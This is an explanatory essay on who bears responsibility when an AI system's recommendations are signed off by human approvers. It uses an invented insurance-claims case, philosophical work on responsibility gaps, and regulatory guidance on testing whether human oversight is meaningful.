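# Assigning responsibility for AI-assisted decisions by who actually decided

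## Decisions, responsibility and levels of autonomy

When an organisation uses an AI system to judge individual cases, it often has a person, the approver, sign each result before it takes effect. Law and office practice usually treat the approver as the one who decided, but whether this is right depends on what happened before the signature. A doctor who reads a scan herself and then agrees with the software has made a decision. An official who signs whatever appears on the screen has given only nominal approval, and the locus of decision, meaning the person, group or system whose judgment settled the case, is elsewhere. Assigning responsibility by who actually decided means identifying this locus first, then basing blame, duties and compensation on it rather than on whose name is on the form.

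In an invented case, an AI system at a health insurer reads each incoming claim and recommends paying or refusing it. Under the company's rules, no recommendation takes effect until a clerk signs it. The clerk signs 300 in an eight-hour day, which allows 96 seconds for each without breaks. One of them wrongly refuses payment for a treatment that the policy covers, and the patient puts the treatment off and becomes much sicker. Two organisations were also involved. The manufacturer designed the system and declared what it was for. The insurer is the deployer, because it put the system to use and set the conditions under which people review its output. Who decided to refuse the claim?

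Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the refusal involves several decisions. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, put a star after "decision" when they mean a machine's output rather than a human decision. In the insurer's case, the system's recommendation is a starred decision. The human decisions are the clerk's decision to sign and the insurer's decisions, months earlier, to buy the system and to expect 300 signatures a day. There are also omissions, such as not opening the patient's file. Someone may be responsible for one of these and not for another, so we can't answer "who is responsible?" without specifying for what, and in which sense of "responsible".

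### What "responsible" can mean

Porter and colleagues, a group of engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, take four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal, role-based, legal and moral.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, even if not the most important one. They suggest testing for it with the NESS condition, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. This means that a cause belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to bring about the harm, and that without it the set would no longer be enough. The clerk's signature passes, since under the insurer's rules the refusal could not have taken effect without one. It passes even if the clerk at the next desk would have signed the same form. The recommendation and the insurer's choice to use the system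 also pass. A rubber stamp is therefore as much a cause as a careful approval, so the two can't be distinguished by causation alone.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The clerk's job is presumably to check each recommendation, so on paper the failure is the clerk's. But Porter and colleagues also say when a role is reasonable to give someone: the duty should be clear and suited to its context, the person should be able to perform it with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. Ninety-six seconds is probably too little to check a medical claim, and a target of 300 a day conflicts with the duty to check at all. The insurer designed the role, and it more obviously failed in its own duty to set up a workable review. The AI system has a role only in the sense that it has tasks. On their account, it has no legal or moral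 duties because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it may fall on a different party. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. A lawyer might bring such a claim against the clerk, but there are easier routes. The patient has a contract with the insurer and none with the clerk. Product liability law may make the manufacturer liable if the system was defective. An employer can also be vicariously liable, meaning liable for an employee's wrong, and Ryan and colleagues (2024) observe in *What's my role?* that this can happen even when the party that pays did nothing to cause the harm. This seems to conflict slightly with *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, which lists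 causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, but the two are consistent if the employee's act can count as the cause.

This scheme divides moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person who was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be (the control condition), and could reasonably have foreseen it (the knowledge condition). The person is also accountable, and so deserves resentment and blame, if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other. The clerk was a cause of the outcome. Control is less clear if refusing to sign at that pace would have meant losing the job. The clerk did not know that this particular recommendation was wrong, but anyone who signs 300 claims mostly unread can foresee that some error will get through. The manager who set the target seems to meet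 both the control and knowledge conditions more clearly, because nobody forced the manager to choose that number and the manager could easily have calculated that it left 96 seconds per claim.

Porter and colleagues discuss a hypothetical ship accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo vessel and sees that it will hit another ship. The data link fails before the operator can change course. The vessel switches to its own collision-avoidance system, but salt covers the cameras, the software does not classify the obstacle in time, and several of the other ship's crew die. The failure to steer is not attributable to the operator, who had no means of steering. But the operator might still have been able to warn the other ship, and failing to do so would be a separate omission that could be attributable to them. Similarly, a clerk who could not have read 300 files may well have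 been able to tell a supervisor so.

A person is answerable for an outcome when others can properly ask them for reasons. The philosopher Graham Hubbs (2013) describes answering for an action as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. Suppose the patient calls to ask why the insurer refused the claim. The clerk can truthfully say only that the system recommended refusal, which explains the decision but doesn't justify it. A manager can give reasons for using the system, but not for refusing this patient's claim. The manufacturer may know how the system weighs evidence in general but still be unable to account for its recommendation on a particular claim.

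Philosophers disagree about whether answerability is a separate kind of responsibility. Porter and colleagues don't give it its own category; in their scheme, it is reasonable to ask people for their reasons once an act is attributable to them. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker holds that the three terms in the title are distinct conceptions of responsibility, and critics have replied that answerability is the only real kind among them. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which Devitt reproduces in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), places answerability under moral responsibility. For practical purposes, the clerk's case is a reason to keep answerability separate, because the clerk supplies the signature but not the reasons. The Declaration also recommends asking to whom someone is responsible, which helps here because the clerk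 owes speed to a supervisor and care to a patient, and cannot deliver both.

### Where scales of autonomy come from

None of these senses depends directly on how automated the work was, so a machine's rank on a scale of automation does not by itself show who decided. Engineers have used such scales for almost fifty years. The best-known early one has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The table paraphrases the levels in the shortened form that became standard after *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) used it.

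| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
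| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The insurer's system is at level 5. It would be at level 6 if refusals went out automatically unless the clerk objected within 96 seconds. But if the clerk signs everything, patients get the same letters at level 5 as they would at level 10. The scale describes what the machine may do without permission, not how the person decides whether to give it, so two offices at level 5 can differ completely in who does the judging.

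A single number also doesn't show which parts of the process are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. At the insurer, the first two stages are highly automated. The system collects the claim, the policy and the medical records, then compares them to work out whether the policy covers the treatment. At the decision stage it makes one recommendation, and at the last stage nothing happens without the clerk. The company can truthfully tell a regulator that a human takes the final step in every case, but the clerk has very little left to decide if the analysis arrives as "not covered" and there is no time to redo it.

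The reverse can also happen. In an older claims office, an assessor might read the whole file and enter "pay", and a computer would then send the money with no further human involvement. The machine performs the final step, but the assessor made the decision. Who performs the last step is therefore poor evidence of who decided. Parasuraman and colleagues made a related point about the people in such systems, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The insurer's clerk checks an assessment instead of making one, which is a different task from the assessor's old job and can go wrong in different ways.

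Newer scales for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, are based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, and an observer can only watch it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale for sorting a company's own agents by risk, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, presents it beside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. The Morris scale uses "consultant" for the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user's. The insurer's clerk, who has to approve everything, is not an "approver" in Feng and colleagues' sense, because at that level the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get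 past or, in the ARC version, in specified risky situations.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as separate from capability, so a very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. By this definition the insurer's system is not very autonomous, because it needs a signature 300 times a day. That is correct as a description of the design, but it would be misleading as a description of whose judgment the patient received. The definition also makes clear that somebody chose the level of autonomy, which matters for responsibility. The insurer could have run the same software with 30 claims a day for each clerk. The insurer, rather than the clerk, chose 300, and so decided how much the clerk would be able to decide.

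### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often use a shorthand with three positions. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can watch and intervene, and out of the loop if they do neither. Very roughly, level 5 on the ten-level scale corresponds to being in the loop, level 6 to being on the loop, and the highest levels to being out of the loop.

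Definitions of the first position, the human in the loop, vary, and whether the clerk qualifies depends on the definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a human in the loop as someone who influences most or all of the system's decisions for as long as it operates, and a human out of the loop as someone who rarely or never monitors the system or intervenes. Our clerk approves 300 decisions a day, which would be enough if the definition required only approval. But because it requires influence, it is doubtful that a clerk who signs everything is in the loop at all, since automatic approval would have produced the same 300 outcomes.

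"Autonomy" is ambiguous in a similar way. Gipiškis and colleagues find that some definitions, including the one in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, treat it as the absence of human oversight, while others treat it as the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) separates three dimensions: independence from direct human intervention, from continuous human oversight, and from explicit human instruction. The insurer's system is not independent of direct intervention, because a person must sign every refusal. But it may be largely independent of explicit instruction, which counting signatures would not reveal, if it learned from past claims how to tell covered treatments from uncovered ones and nobody ever wrote the rule down.

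In her thesis, Porter asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system directly causes harm, which she calls the "locus of moral responsibility question". She answers that responsibility is shared between the people who delegate a task to the system on the ground and those who designed and approved it for that task. Who made the decision is a separate question, and it is an open question whether the same people are responsible. A regulator might infer from a system's level of autonomy that "the human decides", and then conclude that the human is responsible. The first inference requires a test of when an approval is a real decision. The second requires an argument that responsibility follows the decision, and that argument must address the possibility of a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to blame but nobody meets the conditions.

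## The argument that responsibility should follow the decision

A regulator who reads responsibility off a system's level of autonomy is relying on an argument like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it and could have foreseen it.
2. Every outcome has a decision point, at which someone met both conditions.
3. A system's level of autonomy identifies that point.
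4. Therefore, the level of autonomy tells us who is responsible.

The argument is about moral responsibility, since people can be liable without control or foresight.

As written, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Premise 1 makes control and foresight necessary for responsibility, but not sufficient, and premise 2 allows an outcome to have several decision points. Suppose the clerk at the insurer noticed that a refusal was wrong and signed it anyway to keep up with the target. The clerk and the manager who set the target might both meet the conditions, and we could not use a single level of autonomy to divide the blame between them. A defender can add that control and foresight are sufficient for responsibility and that each outcome has only one decision point, but the second claim is hard to believe of any large organisation.

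Ordinary excuses support premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who takes John's lunch. We stop blaming Kurt if we learn that a bully forced him to do it, or that he reasonably mistook the lunch for his own. Yet people sometimes seem responsible for a harm even though they had no control when it happened, or could not have prevented it.

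### Control at an earlier time

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to control the car or foresee anything. We blame her anyway, because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing: her responsibility for the crash traces back to a time when she did meet the conditions for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that tracing can also clear a driver, for instance if someone secretly drugged his tea. They apply the idea to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a collision that he later cannot avoid. But pilots also rely on engineers and inspectors, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may trace to that person instead.

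In the clerk's case, tracing responsibility back mostly leads to the manager who set the target. Premise 1 allows for this if we count control and foresight at earlier times. But the decision point may then come months before the signature, and we can't identify it from a level of autonomy that describes only what happens at the signature.

Porter takes tracing further. In one of her examples, a care home uses lifting robots that adapt to each resident. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull hard enough to wrench his shoulders and wrists. Arguably nobody could have foreseen this. Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to the people who delegated the lifting to the robot, because delegation is an exception to the usual rule that responsibility requires control and knowledge. They also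 deserve blame if they were negligent, if they weighed the size and likelihood of the risks without considering moral values, or if the purpose did not justify the risk.

The comparison with the drunk driver is imperfect because the driver could foresee the crash that happened, whereas the care home could at most foresee that a robot might hurt someone somehow. If such a general expectation counts as foresight, Porter may not need her exception to the knowledge condition. If foresight must be more specific, Porter is rejecting premise 1.

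### An approver who would have been overruled

Premise 1 also leaves it unclear what control is. People can seem responsible for an outcome they couldn't have prevented, even though it is natural to think that controlling an outcome requires being able to prevent it. Suppose another clerk at the insurer has a whole hour for one claim. She reads the file, concludes that the policy excludes the treatment, and signs the refusal. Unknown to her, a supervisor was determined to refuse this claim and would have overruled her if she had declined to sign. She had no power to get the patient the money, but this hardly seems to make her less responsible for the refusal, since she did exactly what she would have done if the supervisor had been away.

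Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) uses a similar case to argue against the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him to do it with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have avoided doing it.

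Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative. Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide (Frankfurt suggests a twitch of the face), and Jones could have given a different sign. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains this reply, known as the "flicker of freedom" response. It works better for the clerk than for Jones, because she could have declined to sign, which is more than a twitch. Her case is therefore a poor counterexample to the principle if we are asking about her act of signing. But the patient would have received the same letter whatever the clerk did, and she still seems responsible for her part in sending it.

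Another pair of Frankfurt's cases is more useful for judging approvals. Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty if he doesn't. In one version, the threat frightens him so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt thinks he is then hardly responsible. In the other version, Jones acts on his original decision, and he is responsible even though the threat would have been enough to move him. Similarly, an insurance clerk might glance at a file, think the refusal is right, and then sign only because of the target. To know whether an approver decided, we have to know what led them to approve. Their agreement with the system and their formal power to overrule it don't settle this.

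The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a theory of control that fits these cases, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on it. People have "guidance control" over an action if the process that led to it was their own and was reasonably responsive to reasons. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made that process their own and can't blame the coin, and the same reasoning applies to an insurer that knowingly settles claims by following software's recommendations without reading them.

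### The responsibility gap

Even if we understand control in this way, premise 2 may be false, because there may be outcomes nobody controlled. Matthias argued this in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name. He starts with ordinary machines and objects. If I burn down my house while using a candle normally, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manufacturer transfers control to the user by giving instructions, so that the user knows what to expect. For a candle, these don't need to be written down.

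A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no fixed behaviour for its manufacturer to describe in instructions. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, even if it could prove that overall waiting times would eventually reach a minimum. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

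In a footnote he considers having a human expert check the output and take responsibility for it. His example is software for diagnosing lung cancer in places that lack a senior pathologist, and he objects that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Many organisations now have a person check the output, but the objection still has some merit. If a pathologist redoes every diagnosis, the software saves no labour, although it may catch what she misses. Someone who can't redo the diagnosis can offer little more than nominal approval.

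Matthias's argument is most convincing about specific errors. He concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers, so even here someone controlled a decision and could foresee its risks. Whether a responsibility gap remains depends on whether people responsible for taking a risk are also responsible for its results.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers a harder case, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The more a weapon chooses its own targets,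 the less fair it is to blame the commander for those choices. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will go astray, but a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow also rules out blaming the machine, because he thinks that punishment requires something that can suffer. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, whom a commander can't fully control but who is too young to be held responsible.

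Unlike Matthias, Sparrow thinks the gap is a reason not to use the technology. He argues that in a just war someone must be responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the dead and for relatives who are entitled to know why they died. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, he says, but combat will become too fast for people to do this. He also doubts that giving a person final approval is enough. A fighter pilot may fire at an icon because software has marked it as hostile, and if the software is wrong, the pilot has relied on a decision that no person made. The insurer's clerk relies on the words "not covered" in the same way.

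How far this argument extends beyond weapons depends on how autonomous the system is. Sparrow says that weapons which merely operate without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. His argument applies only to machines that act on their own reasons, and software that compares claims with policies is probably closer to artillery than to such a machine.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it would matter. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technologies. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in gaps to specify when gaps arise and why we should worry about them. He disputes two common answers, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the rules of just war. These replies are easier to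 accept in the case of the executive at the lift than in that of the insurer's patient. Correcting the software would be a sensible response to the wrong refusal, but the patient would still want someone to explain the refusal.

In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Trystan Goetze argues that the developers and users of a system should take responsibility for its decisions even when they are not clearly to blame, as parents do for a child. They should explain the decision, apologise for mistakes and try to fix them, which would help the patient. They can do all of this without having met the conditions in premise 1.

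Holding the person who decided responsible may not satisfy people who want someone to suffer for the harm. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people want retribution when a robot harms someone, but that there may be nobody who deserves it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a military version of this worry, the "no appropriate subject of punishment objection". Compensation doesn't solve the problem, because a company can pay without anyone deserving punishment. The danger is that people will punish whoever is easiest to find, and an approver is easy to find because they signed the form. Writers on automation call such a person a "moral crumple zone".

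### The problem of many hands

A gap may also arise without an unpredictable machine. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Insurers have the same problem. One team may have chosen the software and another may have tested it before the manager set the target and the clerk signed, so each can blame the others.

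Thompson doesn't think this excuses everyone. He asks what each person caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than automatically holding the person at the top, or everyone, responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) goes through the usual excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is invalid because everyone involved could say it, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance of a particular mistake does not excuse executives who should have known that such mistakes were probable, for example because they rewarded people for finishing quickly. This standard requires fairly little foresight, and the insurer's manager easily meets it. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they did not choose their options, so we should blame them only for what they did with the options they had.

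Thompson accepts that the blame individuals deserve can fall short of the harm done. After a large oil spill, we might blame everyone in proportion to their mistakes and find that the total is still much smaller than the damage. He therefore proposes putting particular people in charge of monitoring how an organisation works and changing it where necessary, so that we know whom to blame if they neglect this. At the insurer, it would be someone's job to notice that clerks have 96 seconds per claim. The people in this role should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because those who know an organisation best often have friends in it.

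Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Some harms may have no decision point, and many have several. A safer premise is that most harms from AI-assisted decisions involve one or more human choices, often about whether and how to use the system, and that particular people are responsible for those choices, though perhaps not for the whole harm.

### Tracking and tracing

Instead of assuming that someone will turn out to be responsible, we could design systems so that someone is. This is one aim of "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two necessary conditions for it:

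- **Tracking.** The decision-making system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or devices separate a person from the final effects.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and the possible effects of using it, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

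Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had some. It was right on similar pictures, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The clerk's approval fails the tracking condition. If the patient's file contained a letter proving that the policy covered the treatment, and the software missed it, the clerk, who signs without reading, would still approve the refusal. The clerk would also have approved a payment if the software had recommended one. The software may respond to the relevant reasons fairly well by itself, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability. In that case, its designers deserve the credit, and the clerk's signature adds no control.

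Tracing can still succeed, because it doesn't have to lead to the clerk. The clerk probably knows that patients may be angry about a refusal but not how the software fails. If the manager understands both, the condition holds and the refusal traces to the manager. Tracing would fail if the knowledge were split between people. For example, the manufacturer's engineers might know that the software misreads certain treatments but assume that clerks will catch the errors, while the manager accepts responsibility for refusals but thinks the software is almost never wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it, and they count it as a responsibility gap.

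Whether the tracking condition is met depends on whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon that can't follow the laws of war may still meet both conditions if a commander knows this and uses it for an unlawful attack, since it does what the commander wants. Likewise, if an insurer wanted quick refusals, right or wrong, its system could track its reasons, and the insurer would plainly be culpable. But if the relevant reasons are the policy's terms and the patient's medical needs, as the insurer presumably tells its customers, the clerk's approval fails the condition.

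### Duties to decide

In some roles, people may not be responsible because they decided, but ought to decide because they are already responsible to the person concerned. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that this is true of judges and doctors. Someone who faces life in prison, or whose life-saving treatment will not be covered, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what the decision means for their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and considers it part of the respect we owe all human beings as moral agents.

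Susienka thinks that AI cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness, does not share human vulnerability, and judges people by data about others rather than as individuals. She thinks something is missing even if human experts would agree with every result, whereas Matthias's gap is a problem only when something goes wrong. Adding a human signature may not help. Susienka expects people who can override a system to do so rarely, because of psychological and institutional pressure to conform. She also distinguishes reporting a result from endorsing it as one's own.

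This argument is open to doubt because doctors also use statistics about similar patients, and many people would probably accept a less personal decision if it were more accurate. Insurers were also refusing claims impersonally long before they had AI, and a clerk who never meets a patient does not have a doctor's relationship with that patient. Susienka argues only that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would leave the limits of that right to public debate. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the insurer owes its patients a human decision.

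When someone has a duty to decide, responsibility need not follow the decision. A judge who signs a sentence without reading the case has not really decided it, but we would still blame the judge, because deciding was the judge's job. Knowing that the decision was made elsewhere would make the failure worse.

### What a level of autonomy would have to identify

Premise 3 appeals to regulators because looking up a level is easier than investigating who controlled and foresaw what. The premise is true only if the level reflects how people use a system as well as how the manufacturer designed it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines fully autonomous weapons this way. Its definition includes weapons with no human in the loop and weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. By the same standard, the insurer's system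 might count as fully autonomous despite the 300 signatures a day.

Some researchers have proposed numerical measures of how much the human contributes. The level would also have to account for decisions made before anyone opened the file, such as the choice of target, because the person with the most control may have made one of them. It would have to identify everyone who meets the conditions. Setting such a level would be more like investigating a particular decision than labelling a product.

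For many purposes, a weaker premise may be enough, namely that the level shows who was supposed to decide and therefore whom to question first. Whether official levels show even this depends on what they classify. The medical software categories classify how people use the output, the driving levels who performs the driving task, and the military definitions who selects the target.

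## When an approval counts as a decision

A level of autonomy may show that someone was supposed to approve an output, but to know whether the approver decided anything, we have to examine the approval itself. Research on human oversight deals with a similar problem. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who supervises an AI system can really reduce its risks. They give four conditions:

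- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, the first three make someone morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they don't specify how much a given job needs.

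Someone can supervise badly and still make the decision, so a test for decisions should drop the condition about intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overturns its high rankings of applicants of colour. Although he is a terrible supervisor, he is certainly deciding who gets in.

Meeting the other conditions isn't enough either, because they only describe what a person is able to do. A clerk with an hour to spare, the whole file and complete freedom to refuse might still approve a claim without checking it. We would hold her responsible because she could have checked, but her judgment didn't determine the outcome. The test therefore needs to cover both whether the approver could make a decision and whether she made one.

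### Conditions an investigator can check

It is easier to find out what was on someone's screen than what they were in a position to know. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes this approach in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document with long lists of questions for organisations to ask about their own reviewers. It published the final guidance that July. Most of what is relevant here fits under four headings.

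| Condition | What to check | The insurer's clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the approver sees the evidence as well as the recommendation, and can correct or add to it | Can open the file, but sees "not covered" first |
| Time | How long the approver spends on each case, and whether there is a daily quota | 96 seconds on average, with a quota of 300 |
| Competence | Whether the approver could decide the case without the system, and knows roughly how it works | Depends on training; a clerk may not be able to judge medical evidence |
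| Freedom to refuse | Whether the approver can overrule the system, and what happens to people who do | Can refuse on paper, but may lose the job by falling behind |

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because a competent person is roughly someone who knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. An investigator should still check competence separately, because there are records of training but not of what someone understood at the time. In medicine, one person may be unable to master both the clinical question and the software, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests giving such reviews to a team.

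A person who is formally allowed to refuse an AI's output may still be unable to do so in practice. In one of the Dutch examples, a monitoring system flags an employee as underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the record. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. They also point out that people may let an output stand, even when they doubt it, if overruling it means filing a report that they would struggle to justify. An insurer that requires a written explanation for each override but none for each approval gives its clerks a reason to agree, because agreeing takes less time.

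Approvers seem to notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Boredom can also undermine an approval, so *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies Sterz and colleagues' four conditions to job design, recommends stimulating tasks and more autonomy.

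### How far 96 seconds goes

The clerk has 96 seconds per file only if all 28,800 seconds of the working day go to the 300 files. An hour of breaks would cut that to 84. Suppose a page has 300 words and the clerk reads 240 words a minute, a normal speed for ordinary prose. A one-page file then takes 75 seconds to read, which leaves 21 of the 96 seconds to compare it with the policy and sign. That might be enough for a simple claim if the clerk knows the policy well.

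A forty-page file takes 50 minutes to read. In 96 seconds, the clerk could read about a page and a quarter, or glance at each page for 2.4 seconds. A clerk who read every such file in full would finish nine a day.

The clerk doesn't need to read all forty pages if the answer is on page 12, and a good interface would show the relevant passage. But the clerk would then be relying on the system to find the evidence against its own recommendation, and it will probably fail to do that when it has misread the file.

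The average can also be misleading. If 290 of the files are simple and take a minute each, the clerk has 19 minutes for each of the other ten. This is a much better use of the day, and some of those ten approvals may be real decisions. An investigator should look at the time spent on each file, not only at the quota. It would be a bad sign if the clerk spent 96 seconds on every file, short or long.

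### Whether an error would have changed the outcome

An approver who has enough time to check an output may still not check it. So we should also ask whether the outcome would have changed if the output had contained an error that a competent reviewer could see. If not, the approval was nominal. We limit the test to errors a competent reviewer could see so that an approver doesn't fail it for missing a skilfully forged medical record. The test applies to errors in both directions. A clerk who would catch a wrongful payment but not a wrongful refusal is deciding only the claims that the AI recommends paying.

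When someone else is waiting to intervene, we should instead ask whether the approver would have refused to sign. The clerk whose supervisor stood ready to overrule her couldn't have changed the outcome, but her judgment settled the claim. Sterz and colleagues might say that she lacked causal power, and she indeed couldn't have protected the patient. If the insurer routinely overruled every refusal, it would be much harder to maintain that any clerk's judgment settled a claim.

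An organisation can test its approvers by planting errors, even though it can't rerun a past approval with a different recommendation. The Dutch regulator also suggested this, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). The insurer could add some claims with known mistakes to the queue, count how many the clerk catches, and remove the ones the clerk misses before any letters go out.

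Planted errors may be easier to spot than the system's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this for software security. Let b(x) be the probability that the system makes an error in case x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. If the two fail independently within each case, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

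If the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for the reviewer, the covariance is positive and more errors get through than you would expect from the two average rates. To estimate the effect, Ghanem divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones. If the reviewer misses 60% of the system's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the results on planted errors make the review look much better than it is.

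A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's failures are independent of the system's, but the review can still be poor. A clerk who signs everything misses all errors of both kinds and also gets a ratio of 1, so the insurer needs the miss rates as well as the ratio.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Organisations often count how many recommendations their staff overrule, because the number is easy to get. If a clerk never overrules the system, the clerk may not be reading its recommendations, or the recommendations may be right.

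If the system makes a visible mistake in one claim out of 100, independently each time, a reviewer who catches every mistake still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 claims without an override. If the system makes a visible mistake in one claim out of 1,000, the chance is about 74%. A day of 300 claims without overrides is therefore suspicious in the first case and normal in the second, and we can't tell which case applies unless someone has independently checked the system's accuracy.

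Frequent overrides don't prove much either. People sometimes distrust software that is more accurate than they are, and a clerk could meet a quota of overrides by picking claims at random. The Dutch regulator, as quoted by PPC Land, treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right. The rate is much more informative when combined with reading times, planted errors and a sample of claims that a second person decided without seeing the recommendation.

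### The line in European law

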